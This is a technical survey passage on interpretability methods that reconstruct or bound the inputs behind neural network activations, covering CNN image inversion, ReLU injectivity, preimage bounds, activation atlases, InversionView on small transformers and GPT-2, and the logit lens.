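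They inverted 100 photographs at 20 successive stages of the network. Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost identical to the original pictures, and those from all the convolutional layers were recognisable, though increasingly fuzzy. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers contained similar parts in different arrangements. For example, the last layers' reconstructions of a flamingo photograph showed several flamingos or pieces of flamingo, at various positions and sizes.

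These late reconstructions were among the most accurate by the researchers' measure, which divided the distance between the activations of the reconstruction and the original photograph by the average distance between the activations of different photographs. This error rarely exceeded 20%, and in the final layer it was 8.5%. It compares activations, not pictures, so a low value means that the classifier produces almost the same numbers for one flamingo as for several. With a much weaker penalty, the activations still matched closely, but the images barely resembled anything natural, as in activation maximisation.

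The method can also invert part of a layer. AlexNet's early channels form two groups that do not exchange information. Inverting each group separately recovered blurred colour from one and fine differences in brightness from the other, though nobody had designed the network to make this split. In a follow-up paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) placed inversion and activation maximisation in a single framework, treating both as searches for natural-looking images whose activations have some chosen property.

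### Training a network to run backwards

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet to reconstruct the original image from that layer's activations, using squared error as the loss. The ideal output is the average of all natural images that produce the activations, weighted by how common they are, which they call the expected pre-image. This average is blurred where those images differ. A trained decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

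Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked much like the input, with less fine detail at each successive layer. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. But even from the final layer, which has one number for each of 1,000 classes, the decoder recovered the colours and the rough positions of large objects.

Colour in a reconstruction is weak evidence on its own that the layer encodes colour, because a decoder can fill in likely colours it learned in training. Dosovitskiy and Brox had also trained decoders for older, hand-designed image descriptors computed from greyscale pictures. These decoders produced coloured images, often with the right colours for sky, sea and grass, and occasionally with the wrong ones. Dosovitskiy and Brox ruled out this explanation for AlexNet by changing the hue of a red apple in a photograph to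 green and to blue, and finding that the decoder could recover the colour precisely from the final layer.

Keeping only the five largest of the 1,000 final values ruined the reconstruction, while removing those five did little harm. In the first fully connected layer, setting every non-zero activation to the same value hardly changed the result, so nearly all the recoverable information was in which units were active. This fits the geometry above, because the on/off pattern of 4,096 units supplies 4,096 inequalities, which together can closely constrain the input even without exact values.

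It may also explain why the two methods give different results for the upper layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions are sharper but lose colour and position completely. Their search accepts an image once its activations are close to the target, and small activations contribute little to that distance. If the small activations carry the colour, an image with the wrong colours can still be close to the target. A property missing from an optimised reconstruction may therefore still be present in the layer.

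### When an activation determines its input

Behrmann and colleagues counted equations in a network for handwritten digits that took 784-pixel images and had 3,500 units in its first layer. When at least 784 of those units were active, no other image produced the same activation. When fewer than about 723 were active, the preimage was unbounded, provided that pixels may take any value. Inequalities alone could in theory narrow a preimage to a point, but this is unlikely in practice because too many boundaries would have to meet there. In another network, with only 100 units in its first layer, the researchers altered a "3" into images that looked like a "6" and a "4" without changing any first-layer activation, so all later layers also responded identically to the three images.

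A unique input may still be hard to recover. Suppose two active units compute x1 + x2 and x1 + 1.01x2. Together they determine both inputs, but an error of 0.01 in the second value changes the recovered x2 by 1. In a small convolutional network, Behrmann and colleagues found that activations became steadily less sensitive to some changes in the input over the first five layers, which makes the inverse increasingly unstable.

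A stricter requirement is that a layer distinguish every possible pair of inputs. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues proved in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) that a ReLU layer needs at least 2n units to do this for n-dimensional inputs. In a layer without biases, no unit is active for both x and −x, and each of these inputs needs n active units. 2n units are enough if the weights come in opposite pairs, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

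A layer with random weights needs more units, because some inputs activate far fewer than half of them. A little over 2n units will usually be enough to recover any one given input, since it activates about half. Puthawala and colleagues showed that the width at which a random layer starts to distinguish every pair of inputs lies between 3.3n and 10.5n, and *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) describes a conjecture that it was about 8.34n. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (Xie, October 2026) proves that there is a sharp threshold. As layers grow, the probability that a layer distinguishes every pair tends to zero below a fixed ratio of units to n and to one above it. The proof places this ratio between 4 and 7, and numerical calculations put it near 6.698.

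These results cover all possible inputs, which is more than image inversion needs. AlexNet's first layer turns 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers into 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400, a ratio of 1.88. Some different inputs still produce the same output, yet Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered photographs from this layer almost perfectly. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays, and a layer can produce the same output for many inputs that look nothing like photographs while producing different outputs for any two photographs.

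Depth makes the problem harder. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, showed that linear programming, a standard method for solving equations and inequalities together, can invert a single layer. With four layers, even deciding whether any input produces a given output is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. But if the weights are random and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before, one can almost always solve the layers one by one, starting from the output. The width condition suits image generators, which expand a short code into a picture, better than classifiers, which mostly narrow towards the output.

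### Sparse activations and sparse weights

Sparse activations make the original input harder to recover, because fewer active units give fewer equations, but they can make it easier to find some input that matches the activations. Arora, Liang and Ma (2015), in *Why are deep nets reversible*, construct such an input without a search. They send each active unit's value back along its connections, add up what arrives at each input unit, apply a ReLU and set a random selection of the results to zero.

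When this input passes forward through the layer, each active unit receives its own value multiplied by the squares of its weights. Squares are never negative, so these contributions add up. Contributions from the other units have random signs, so they largely cancel, and a negative bias removes the small remainder from units that should be inactive. If k units are active and the constructed input has t non-zero entries, the squared error is roughly k/t of the activation's squared length, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof requires weights that behave like random numbers and a t between k and k². The researchers extended it to three layers.

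There is less theory for sparse weights than for dense ones. *Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2013) applies the same backward step to a linear layer with randomly placed connections. On average, this step gives the right answer, and repeated corrections remove the remaining error unless some combinations of inputs barely affect the output. At the time, mathematicians had proved a limit on how many corrections are needed for dense random weights, but not for sparse ones. Lei and colleagues note that certain random sparse matrices of zeros and ones meet the condition their method needs to tolerate noise.

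However, training does not place connections at random. It may leave an input with no connection to any active unit, and then no method can recover that input from the activation. The zero weights in the three-input network make its equations short enough to solve by hand, but they don't add equations.

### Bounds with guarantees

Finding a hundred matching inputs by search cannot show that they are typical of the preimage. An exact description of the preimage can show this, but it has to treat every on/off pattern of the units separately. Each extra unit can double the number of patterns, so twenty units allow up to about a million.

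Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, instead compute a region guaranteed to contain the whole preimage. They choose a direction, calculate a bound on how far the preimage extends that way, and discard everything past it. For the activation (0.5, 0), the bounds along the axes include x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.5. The resulting box still contains (1, 1, 1), which produces (1, 0) rather than (0.5, 0), but bounds on x1 + x2 exclude that point.

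Finding the exact limit in a deep network would take too long, so the INVPROP algorithm replaces each ReLU that could be either on or off with a triangle that contains its graph. The resulting limit is looser but still valid. The algorithm then uses the required output to narrow the range of every unit, which shrinks the triangles, and repeats the calculation. On a controller with two state variables, its bounds were 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work. INVPROP also helped to verify a model with 167,000 neurons, but that task, showing that small changes to an input could not alter its classification, did not require a map of the preimage.

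*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds inner bounds, which are regions where every input is guaranteed to give the required output. The method splits the input space into pieces, bounds the network within each, and keeps splitting to improve the fit. The paper's running example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units, and the method is also applied to handwritten-digit classifiers.

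Such methods usually start from a condition like "class 1 scores highest", which a sizeable region of inputs satisfies. The preimage of an exact activation may have no volume, like the line segment for (0.5, 0.2), so no solid region can fit inside it. The ε-preimage avoids this by including every input whose activation is within a distance ε of the target, which thickens the segment into a narrow rod.

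Computing preimage bounds is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, therefore compute bounds with statistical guarantees that hold with high confidence. They use a collection of random decision trees to generate candidate regions, then refine the regions with further sampling. The guarantees concern how much of each region is correct and how much of the preimage the regions cover.

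### Activation atlases

Inverting one activation shows how a layer represents one input. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted a map of a whole layer, and obtained one by inverting averages:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and record the layer's activation vector at one random position in each.
2. Arrange the vectors on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
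3. Lay a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Generate an image for each average and display it in its cell.

In one middle layer, the areas progress from animal heads to fur, then to legs, bare ground, beaches and open water. Sand and water have separate areas in this layer, but a later layer has a single area that combines them and supports the class "sandbar".

The search that produces these images maximises the dot product of the activation and the target, multiplied by a power of the cosine between them. It does not minimise a distance, so the images are not inversions in the strict sense. In the three-input network, the activation (1, 0), which leaves h2 silent, gives the largest dot product with the target (0.4, 0.3). Multiplying by the cosine once moves the best activation to about (0.65, 0.35), which is much closer to the target in direction but still not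 equal to it. Reinbold and Westermann (2020) point out in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* that in real networks, too, the activation of an optimised image can differ substantially from the one it was optimised for.

Averaging also means that an atlas image can represent a combination of activations that no input produces. For example, two units that compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) can produce (1, 0) or (0, 1), but never the average, (0.5, 0.5), because they cannot both be active. The size of the grid cells affects what the averages hide, and the map covers only activations that occur in the sampled photographs.

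Even so, Carter and colleagues could test predictions drawn from the atlases. In an atlas comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", one image on the shark side resembled the red stitching of a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top class to "great white shark". The researchers tried ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 photographs, and about two in five photographs switched to the intended class. They used patches of random noise as a control, to check that the chosen patches did more than cover up evidence for the original class.

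### Reconstruction and usable information

A good reconstruction does not show that a layer has organised the information for later use, because untrained networks can also allow good reconstructions. The argument by Arora and colleagues applies to random weights, and *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) cites experiments in which convolutional networks with random weights reconstructed images well. To credit training with a reconstruction, a researcher would first have to compare it with the result from a randomly initialised copy of the same network.

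One test of whether information is usable is whether the next unit can compute it with a weighted sum and a threshold. If a layer passes on two inputs unchanged, each 0 or 1, they can be reconstructed perfectly. But the next unit cannot detect whether exactly one of them is 1, because either input alone would have to push the sum over the threshold, and then both together would too. A layer that outputs the absolute difference between the inputs gives the answer directly, but the input cannot be reconstructed because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activation. Being able to reconstruct the input is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a particular piece of information about it to be usable in this sense.

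When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet's layers together with the decoder, reconstructions from the upper layers improved greatly, and those from the last convolutional layer became almost perfect. Layers of the same size can therefore keep much more of the image than they do when trained only to classify. The original layers did keep the apple's colour. Changing the photograph's hue also changed AlexNet's predictions, which is separate evidence that colour matters to the classifier.

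## Sampling the inputs that share an activation in small transformers

A search can't reconstruct text through slight changes, as it can with a photograph's pixels, because letters are discrete. Trying every string works only for tiny tasks, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. A decoder that returns an average doesn't help either, since the average of two sentences is not a sentence. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a decoder to write many different strings for one activation, then ran each string through the original network to check whether it produced a similar activation.

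The method starts from the idea that an activation encodes whatever the inputs that produce it (its preimage) have in common. Suppose an activation in a language model stays the same whenever the subject of the sentence is John and changes whenever it is anyone else. When the subject is John, the activation gives later layers that information and nothing else about the sentence.

### From one activation to many strings

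Two different inputs rarely produce exactly the same activation in a real transformer, so Huang and colleagues use the ε-preimage:

B = {x in X : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

Here z is the activation under study, called the query activation, and f(x) is the activation that another input x produces at the same place in the network. D is a measure of distance, ε is a threshold, and X is the set of valid inputs. For the small models, D is the Euclidean distance divided by the length of z.

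In the three-input network, the activation (0.4, 0.3) has length 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 allows activations up to 0.05 away. Of the 1,331 inputs with one decimal place, only the four exact matches qualify. An ε of 0.2 allows activations up to 0.1 away, and 20 inputs qualify. For these inputs, x1 + x2 is no longer always 1.4, but it stays between 1.3 and 1.5.

For a transformer, the method has five steps:

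1. Run the network on many inputs and record each activation with the input that produced it.
2. Train a decoder, itself a transformer, to write out the input one token at a time, given the activation and a label for its place in the network.
3. Give the decoder the query activation and sample many strings.
4. Run each string through the original network, measure D at every token, and keep the smallest value.
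5. Compare the strings inside ε with those outside, and look for what only the ones inside share.

In step 3, the decoder's samples tend to stay close to the original input, because the decoder is trained to reproduce it exactly. Huang and colleagues spread the samples out in two ways, by adding random noise to the activation and by raising the temperature, a number that divides the decoder's score for each possible next token before the scores become probabilities. For example, a temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to reward a generator for the activations its text produces, rather than for reproducing the original input exactly.

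### Counting letters

The simplest case study uses a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer and a width of 64. The model counts how often a target letter occurs in a string. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because the target letter, v, occurs eight times before the bar. Each string contains three different letters, and each letter occurs between one and nine times. The model answers 99.53% of the test strings correctly.

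For the string "uuuubbmuubmuub|m:", the answer is 2. In the first layer, the attention head at the final m gathers information from the two earlier m's, and the MLP then processes the result. In the second layer, the head at the colon attends to the final m and copies information from it, and the model predicts the answer from the colon's residual stream.

Huang and colleagues used the samples to compare the information in activations before and after the first MLP. Their query string contained the target letter, a, seven times. Before the MLP, some strings with eight a's were only about 0.065 from the query activation, while one with seven was 0.117 away. At ε = 0.1, the activation therefore encoded the letter but only roughly its count. After the MLP, the examples with seven a's were all within 0.016, and the nearest with eight was 0.158 away. The count was already present before the MLP,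 but the MLP separated neighbouring counts much more clearly.

The activation at the colon largely doesn't encode which letter is the target. For "uuuubbmuubmuub|m:", the closest string that the decoder generated was "kekkkekeeeeezzkkk|z:", at a distance of 0.038. Other strings inside ε had h, a or n as the target letter, and in every one the target letter occurred exactly twice. A string with three occurrences was 0.230 away. The decoder finished one of the strings inside ε with the wrong answer, 3, but this doesn't affect the activation at the colon, which depends only on the text up to that point.

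One string with the correct count was 0.126 away, so the activation at the colon must encode something besides the count. This extra information is partly the string's approximate length, which the samples inside ε also tend to share. Longer strings usually contain more of each letter, so length is a rough clue to the count.

### Testing the route with activation patching

The samples cannot show whether the model uses this information to answer, so Huang and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They paired each string with a contrast string that differs in one letter and has a different answer. For example, changing the first u in "uuuubbmuubmuub|m:" to m raises the answer from 2 to 3. They then copied chosen activations from the contrast run into a run on the original string, and measured how far the logit for 2 fell relative to the logit for 3. If those activations carry the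 count, the model should switch from 2 to 3.

They replaced the heads' outputs cumulatively, one at a time, and credited each head with the additional change. When they started with the first layer, the head at the target letter accounted for the whole effect, and then replacing the output of the second-layer head at the colon changed almost nothing. When they started with the second layer, the second-layer head accounted for the whole effect and the first-layer head added nothing. This is expected if the two heads form a chain, with the second passing on what the first has gathered.

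However, the result depends on the contrast strings. When Huang and colleagues used random strings with different answers, which could also differ in length and target letter, other activations mattered too. The position of the colon had a noticeable effect, as did a first-layer head output that averages over the whole string. The chain of two heads does the exact counting, but the model combines it with rough clues such as length, which contrast strings of the same length could not have revealed.

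Replacing only part of an activation can create an effect that does not exist in normal use. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always either (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the output depends only on the second number. Since that number is always 0, neither number explains any difference in normal output. Replacing the component of (1, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with that of (−1, 0) gives (0, −1), which the network never produces on its own, and the output changes. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) discusses this illusion, which Makelov and colleagues identified in 2023. Replacing a head's whole output, as in the counting experiment, avoids this error because the head produces the new value on another string.

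### Adding three-digit numbers

The addition model has two layers with four heads each and a width of 32. It takes a string such as "362+405=" and writes the answer from left to right, and it answers 98.01% of test sums correctly. The first digit of the answer is difficult because it may depend on a carry from the tens, which may depend on a carry from the ones.

The model has to produce this first digit from its activations at the equals sign. Huang and colleagues read them as follows:

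| Activation at the equals sign | What the inputs inside ε share |
|---|---|
| First layer, heads 1 to 3 | One or both hundreds digits in each head, and always both across the three |
| First layer, head 4 | The tens digits, often only approximately, and whether they produce a carry |
| Residual stream after these heads | Both hundreds digits, and whether the tens produce a carry |
| Second layer, head 2 | Usually one or both hundreds digits and the carry from the tens |
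| Second layer, other heads | Less precise versions of the same information |

In one example, the hundreds digits were 6 and 8. Every sample within ε for the first head had these two digits in the hundreds place, in either order, while the other digits varied freely. Swapping the two digits hardly changed the activation, which suits addition because the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum.

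The samples also revealed information that one could not have inferred from the attention weights. In another example, the fourth head attended almost entirely to one tens digit, an 8, but its activation also carried information about the other tens digit. In every sample inside ε, that second digit was at least 4, enough to produce a carry. When Huang and colleagues wrote sums with a smaller second digit, the activations were far from the query and the head's attention pattern changed, so the lack of attention to the second digit itself conveys something about that digit.

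When adding two digits, the model usually stores pairs with the same sum differently, even though it needs only the sum. For example, other pairs that add up to 7 gave activations far from that of 2 and 5. Huang and colleagues found that the model stored a pair purely as its sum only when the two tens digits add up to 9, where 7 and 2, 6 and 3, and 5 and 4 are interchangeable. They suggest that the model groups these pairs because they need special treatment. A sum of 9 is the only one for which a carry from the ones changes whether the tens produce a carry.

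This special case explains all of the model's mistakes. Compare 255 + 244 = 499 with 255 + 246 = 501. Both sums have the same hundreds and tens digits, so the first digit of the answer depends on the ones digits. The samples showed no route that consistently brings the carry from the ones to the equals sign. Huang and colleagues found that the tens digits added up to 9 in every sum the model got wrong. The model gets 80.06% of such test sums right. They make up about a tenth of all sums, so the 19.94% error rate on them gives an overall error rate of 1.99%, which matches the observed total.

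The special cases also show that the interpretation of the heads is incomplete. The model does better than the roughly 50% accuracy it would get by guessing whether there is a carry, so it must obtain some information about the ones digits. It has not simply memorised the answers, because its accuracy on such sums in the training data is almost the same, at 80.45%. Two second-layer heads occasionally encode a blurred version of the ones digits.

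Patching supported the rest of the circuit. When the contrast sum differed only in its hundreds digits, replacing the output of the fourth head had no effect, while replacing the outputs of the first three heads and the second head of the next layer had substantial effects. Replacing the second-layer head's output had no further effect once its inputs from the first layer had been replaced. When only the tens digits differed, the fourth head became important. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment for the other digits of the answer, for which the model's method depends on whether the answer has three or four digits. In all these tests, no activation outside their proposed circuit contributed more than 5.92% of the total effect.

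### Tracking names in GPT-2 small

The next case study used GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model's task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) had already identified 26 attention heads involved in this task, using experiments tailored to different groups of heads. InversionView's results could therefore be compared with their findings.

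A two-layer decoder was again sufficient. In one example from a head that Wang and colleagues called a name mover, every sample within ε had "Justin" as the recipient, while the other names, places and objects varied. For another head, the samples shared the order in which the giver and the recipient first appeared, but not their names. Wang and colleagues had needed several sets of specially altered sentences to separate information about names from information about positions.

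The two methods led to different interpretations of 3 of the 26 heads. Two of these heads attend from the second occurrence of a name to the first. Wang and colleagues had supposed that they copy the position of the first occurrence, but the sampled inputs shared the name rather than its position. The earlier experiments had established only where the heads attend, so the samples are more direct evidence of what they copy.

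For the third head, the samples had almost nothing in common. Wang and colleagues had shown by patching that this head affects the answer, so it presumably encodes something. It may encode that the sentence contains a repeated name. Huang and colleagues trained the decoder only on sentences with a repeated name, so nearly all of its samples had one too, and this property could not distinguish the samples inside ε from those outside. The method can reveal only distinctions that exist within the chosen set of inputs, X.

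### A limited trial on GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues studied how 25 heads in the upper half of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, contribute to completing factual statements such as "LGA 775 is created by", where the answer is Intel. They did not try to work out a whole circuit for the model. They built the decoder from a pretrained model, GPT-2 Medium, because it now had to generate other subjects with the same property, which requires knowledge of the world.

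Some heads consistently encoded the relation, such as "developed by". Others encoded something about the subject, such as a connection with the Czech Republic or with computer hardware. This was often the subject's most prominent attribute, whether or not it was relevant to the statement. The finding fits a proposal that the model adds up separate contributions, with some heads raising the scores of answers that suit the subject and others those that suit the relation. Under this proposal, only an answer that suits both, such as Intel, gets a high total. But 25 heads are too few to rule out other mechanisms.

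One set of samples revealed that the model mistakenly associated "U of York" with Canada. The inputs within ε were related to Canada and included York University, which is in Toronto, and "U of York". "University of York", the English institution, was outside ε. When Huang and colleagues gave the model "U of York is located in", its most likely continuations included "Toronto" and "Canada".

At ordinary temperature, 36.0% of the decoder's samples fell within the standard threshold of 0.1, compared with 88.6% for addition and 67.7% for counting. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) later developed activation inversion for larger language models.

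### Choosing a threshold and a distance

Changing ε can change the description of an activation. Huang and colleagues examined a second-layer head just after the model had written the first digit of the answer to 920 + 878. In all the samples within 0.016 of the query activation, the tens digits were 2 and 7. Between 0.030 and 0.124, the tens digits were other pairs that add up to 9, and the hundreds digits were still 9 and 8. From 0.211 the hundreds digits changed too, although the tens digits usually still added up to 9. Samples with hundreds digits 9 and 8 but tens digits adding up to 10 were farther away, at about 0.41. The activation therefore encodes the exact tens digits weakly, and both their sum and the hundreds digits much more strongly. Listing the samples in order of distance shows all these levels of detail, while a single threshold shows only one.

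Looking only at the nearest samples can be misleading. At the plus sign in 982 + 347, the closest samples all began with 98, as if the activation encoded the first two digits. But when Huang and colleagues calculated this activation for every possible input, no two values were more than 0.0184 apart. The standard threshold of ε = 0.1 therefore admits every input, which correctly suggests that the activation contains almost no usable information. Replacing the activation with its average had a negligible effect on the model's output.

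That check was necessary because a small difference between activations can still be important. D weights every direction equally, but later layers may amplify some directions and discard others. A difference of 0.05 in a direction that strongly affects a later head could matter more than a difference of 0.5 elsewhere.

For GPT-2 small, Huang and colleagues switched from normalised Euclidean distance to cosine distance. With Euclidean distance and an ε of 0.1, many activations had very few samples, and some had none. They suspected this was because the model's activations have 768 dimensions instead of 32 or 64. But the two distances also have different scales. For vectors of equal length, the normalised Euclidean distance is the square root of twice the cosine distance, so a cosine distance of 0.1 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.45. The switch therefore made the threshold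 much looser, and a Euclidean ε of 0.4 gave the same readings. The cosine threshold of 0.25 for GPT-2 XL is looser still, at about 0.71 on the Euclidean scale.

Larger activations also combine many kinds of information. If one encodes both the current word and its position, a close match must agree on both, and there may be few such inputs. The stronger signal can also dominate the distance between activations and hide a weaker one that some attention head uses. Huang and Hahn address these problems by splitting GPT-2 small's activations into parts. Their training procedure rotates the activation space and divides it so that each activation has close neighbours within every part. They then search about 1.2 million stored activations for ones with a similar part, instead of training a decoder.

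For one occurrence of the word "a", the matches in one part shared the current word, in another the previous word, in a third the position in the text, and in a fourth the topic of licences and permissions. These parts encoded the same kinds of information for other words. But the search can return only texts already in the collection. For some activations it found too few matches at the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.85, so Huang and Hahn lowered it to about 0.7. They could not interpret some of the smaller parts.

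### Inputs that the decoder misses

Huang and colleagues distinguish correctness, which means that every string presented as part of the ε-preimage belongs there, from completeness, which means that the samples represent the whole ε-preimage. The method guarantees correctness, however poor the decoder is, because the original network checks each string. Rerunning the samples cannot show whether other kinds of input are missing.

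An activation looks more specific than it is when the decoder misses some of the inputs that share it. Suppose the decoder had generated 7 and 2 for the activation that stores only their sum, 9, but never 6 and 3 or 5 and 4. Every sample would have passed the check, and a reader would have wrongly concluded that the activation stores the individual digits.

Huang and colleagues argue that training discourages such gaps, because a decoder that gives some inputs a very low probability has a high loss on them. This effect is weaker for rare inputs, which contribute little to the average loss. The researchers therefore tested completeness directly on the addition task, which has only 900 × 900 = 810,000 possible inputs. For eight randomly chosen query activations, they calculated the distance of every input and the probability that the decoder would generate it.

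No input inside ε had a disproportionately low probability. The probability fell gradually with distance, and some inputs near the edge of the ε-preimage were fairly unlikely at a temperature of 1 without noise. Raising the temperature to 2 or adding noise made the probabilities inside ε much more even. Some distant inputs were also likely to appear, but the rerun excludes them.

This is good evidence for those eight activations, but a limited number of samples leaves some uncertainty even if the decoder has no gaps. If a certain kind of input makes up 1% of the decoder's output, 100 independent samples will contain none of it about 37% of the time. Someone also has to notice what the samples share. In a trial on the addition task, Claude 3, a language model from 2024, identified the main pattern in almost every case but sometimes called a pattern universal when the samples included a counterexample.

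Nobody can enumerate every sentence that GPT-2 XL might receive, so when the decoder found few varied samples close to an activation, Huang and colleagues could not tell whether such inputs were rare or the decoder had missed them. The alternative is to write counterexamples by hand. If a head seems to encode the name "Justin", one can replace the name, run the new sentence through the model and measure how far its activation is from the original. A sentence without "Justin" whose activation is within ε of the original would refute the interpretation, even if the decoder could never have generated that sentence. All the counterexamples that Huang and colleagues tried fell outside ε, which supports their interpretations, but they tested only the alternatives they thought of.

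## Feeding intermediate states to an output decoder

InversionView needs a decoder trained on activations from the parts of the network under study. But every network already contains a decoder for its final internal state, because its last layers turn that state into an output. Researchers can feed this decoder a state from the middle of the network and examine the output.

The decoder's output is meaningful only if the middle layers use the same format as the states the decoder learned to handle. Suppose a decoder turns the state (0, 1) into the word "Mars" and (1, 0) into "red". If a middle layer stores Mars as (1, 0), and later layers swap the two numbers, decoding the middle layer gives "red", even though that layer encodes Mars.

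### Intermediate boards in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells in which fixed rules determine each board from the previous one, so researchers can calculate the correct intermediate boards and compare them with a decoder's output. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network to predict the fourth board from the first. An encoder turns the first board into a hidden state, a block of layers updates this state three times using the same weights, and a decoder turns the result into the fourth board. A second loss, the autoencoder loss, trained the encoder and decoder to reproduce the first board with no updates in between. The decoder therefore learned to decode the first and last hidden states, but nothing in the training required the two in between to be readable.

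After training, the researchers applied the decoder to those two states and rounded each cell to live or dead. A decoded board matches if at least 95% of its cells agree with one of the true intermediate boards. The first match to a true board earns 1 point, and any further match to the same board earns 0.5. The score is the total points divided by the number of intermediate boards or the number of intermediate hidden states, whichever is smaller. For example, if both decoded boards match the true second board, the score is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

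The score averaged 0.99 over 42 networks, but it was 0.56 without the autoencoder loss and 0.40 when each update had its own weights. Both drops fit the shared-format assumption. When updates share weights, the same layers have to process both the encoder's output and their own, which favours a single format.

The networks also learned the boards in order. On average, the decoded second board reached 98% accuracy 5,533 training steps before the fourth, and the third reached it 2,773 steps before the fourth. This suggests that the networks calculate each board from the previous one, although Wichers and colleagues did not test this by changing the intermediate states.

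### Training the decoder to produce realistic boards

A decoder may fail on a format only slightly different from the one it learned. To compensate, the researchers trained it further against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real Game of Life boards from decoded ones. This adversarial training rewards the decoder for fooling the discriminator and leaves the encoder and the recurrent layers unchanged. Its effect varied widely:

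| Game steps | Network updates | Autoencoder loss | Shared weights | Score without adversarial training | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | No | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3 | No | Yes | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The largest gain came when the network had fewer updates than the game had steps, so it could not simply calculate one board per update.

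The discriminator rewards any realistic board, even an incorrect one. In the Game of Life, the researchers can detect wrong boards by scoring them against the true ones. When nobody knows a network's intermediate states, adversarial training could make the pictures more convincing without making them more accurate. The averages of 0.99, 0.56 and 0.40 also depend on knowing the true boards, because they use the better of the two decoders for each network.

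In a separate experiment, the same group trained a recurrent network to predict only the number of live cells on a later board, which is a harder test because the network never has to output a board. They trained the decoder to reconstruct the first board, again with adversarial training, and then applied it to the later hidden states. The correlation between decoded and true boards averaged between 0.73 and 0.93, depending on the number of game steps and network updates. These correlations are not comparable with the matching scores, since a decoded board can correlate well with the true one and still have more than 5% of its cells wrong.

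### No sign of search in a chess network

The researchers wanted to find out whether a network plans by considering possible future states, so they used a pretrained AlphaZero-type chess network, which takes a position and outputs a move and an evaluation. They kept its weights fixed and trained a decoder on two of its layers. The decoder had to output the current board from the first layer and the board after the chosen move from the last layer before the two outputs split. If the network considered other moves along the way, the decoder might show the resulting positions when applied to the layers in between.

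It mostly produced the current position with apparently random pieces added or removed. In one case, a rook vanished and a queen appeared. Some layers gave legal queen moves, but inconsistently, and adversarial training did not noticeably help. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge this failure as a limit of their approach for more complex models.

Two explanations remain open. The network may not search at all, or it may search in a more abstract format than the one it uses for boards. A plan such as attacking the kingside does not specify where every piece will stand, so a decoder would have no single board to draw. The test also lacked both conditions that had helped in the Game of Life. The chess network was trained without an autoencoder loss, and networks of this type have separate weights in each layer. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the network does not search.

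### The logit lens

A language model's final step multiplies the last residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) applied this step to the residual streams of earlier layers. This method, the logit lens, converts one residual stream vector into a probability for every token and requires no training.

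In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense or words that were merely the right part of speech, and the middle layers gave guesses close to the final one. For a passage containing "an autoregressive language model", an early guess for what followed "aut" was "oreceptor", which later became the correct "oregressive".

There are two reasons to expect such a shared format. Layers only add to the stream, so information can easily stay where it is. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But neither reason guarantees a shared format. Rotating the stream need not change what a model does, so each layer could use a different rotation, and the logit lens would then give nonsense.

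It can also miss information that the model has kept. When a passage repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the decoded predictions until the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the first "plasma" in order to copy it, presumably in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't pick up.

The method works much worse on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that for BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favoured certain tokens regardless of context, and its average distribution over tokens differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models,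 one about 75 times larger than the other, differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.
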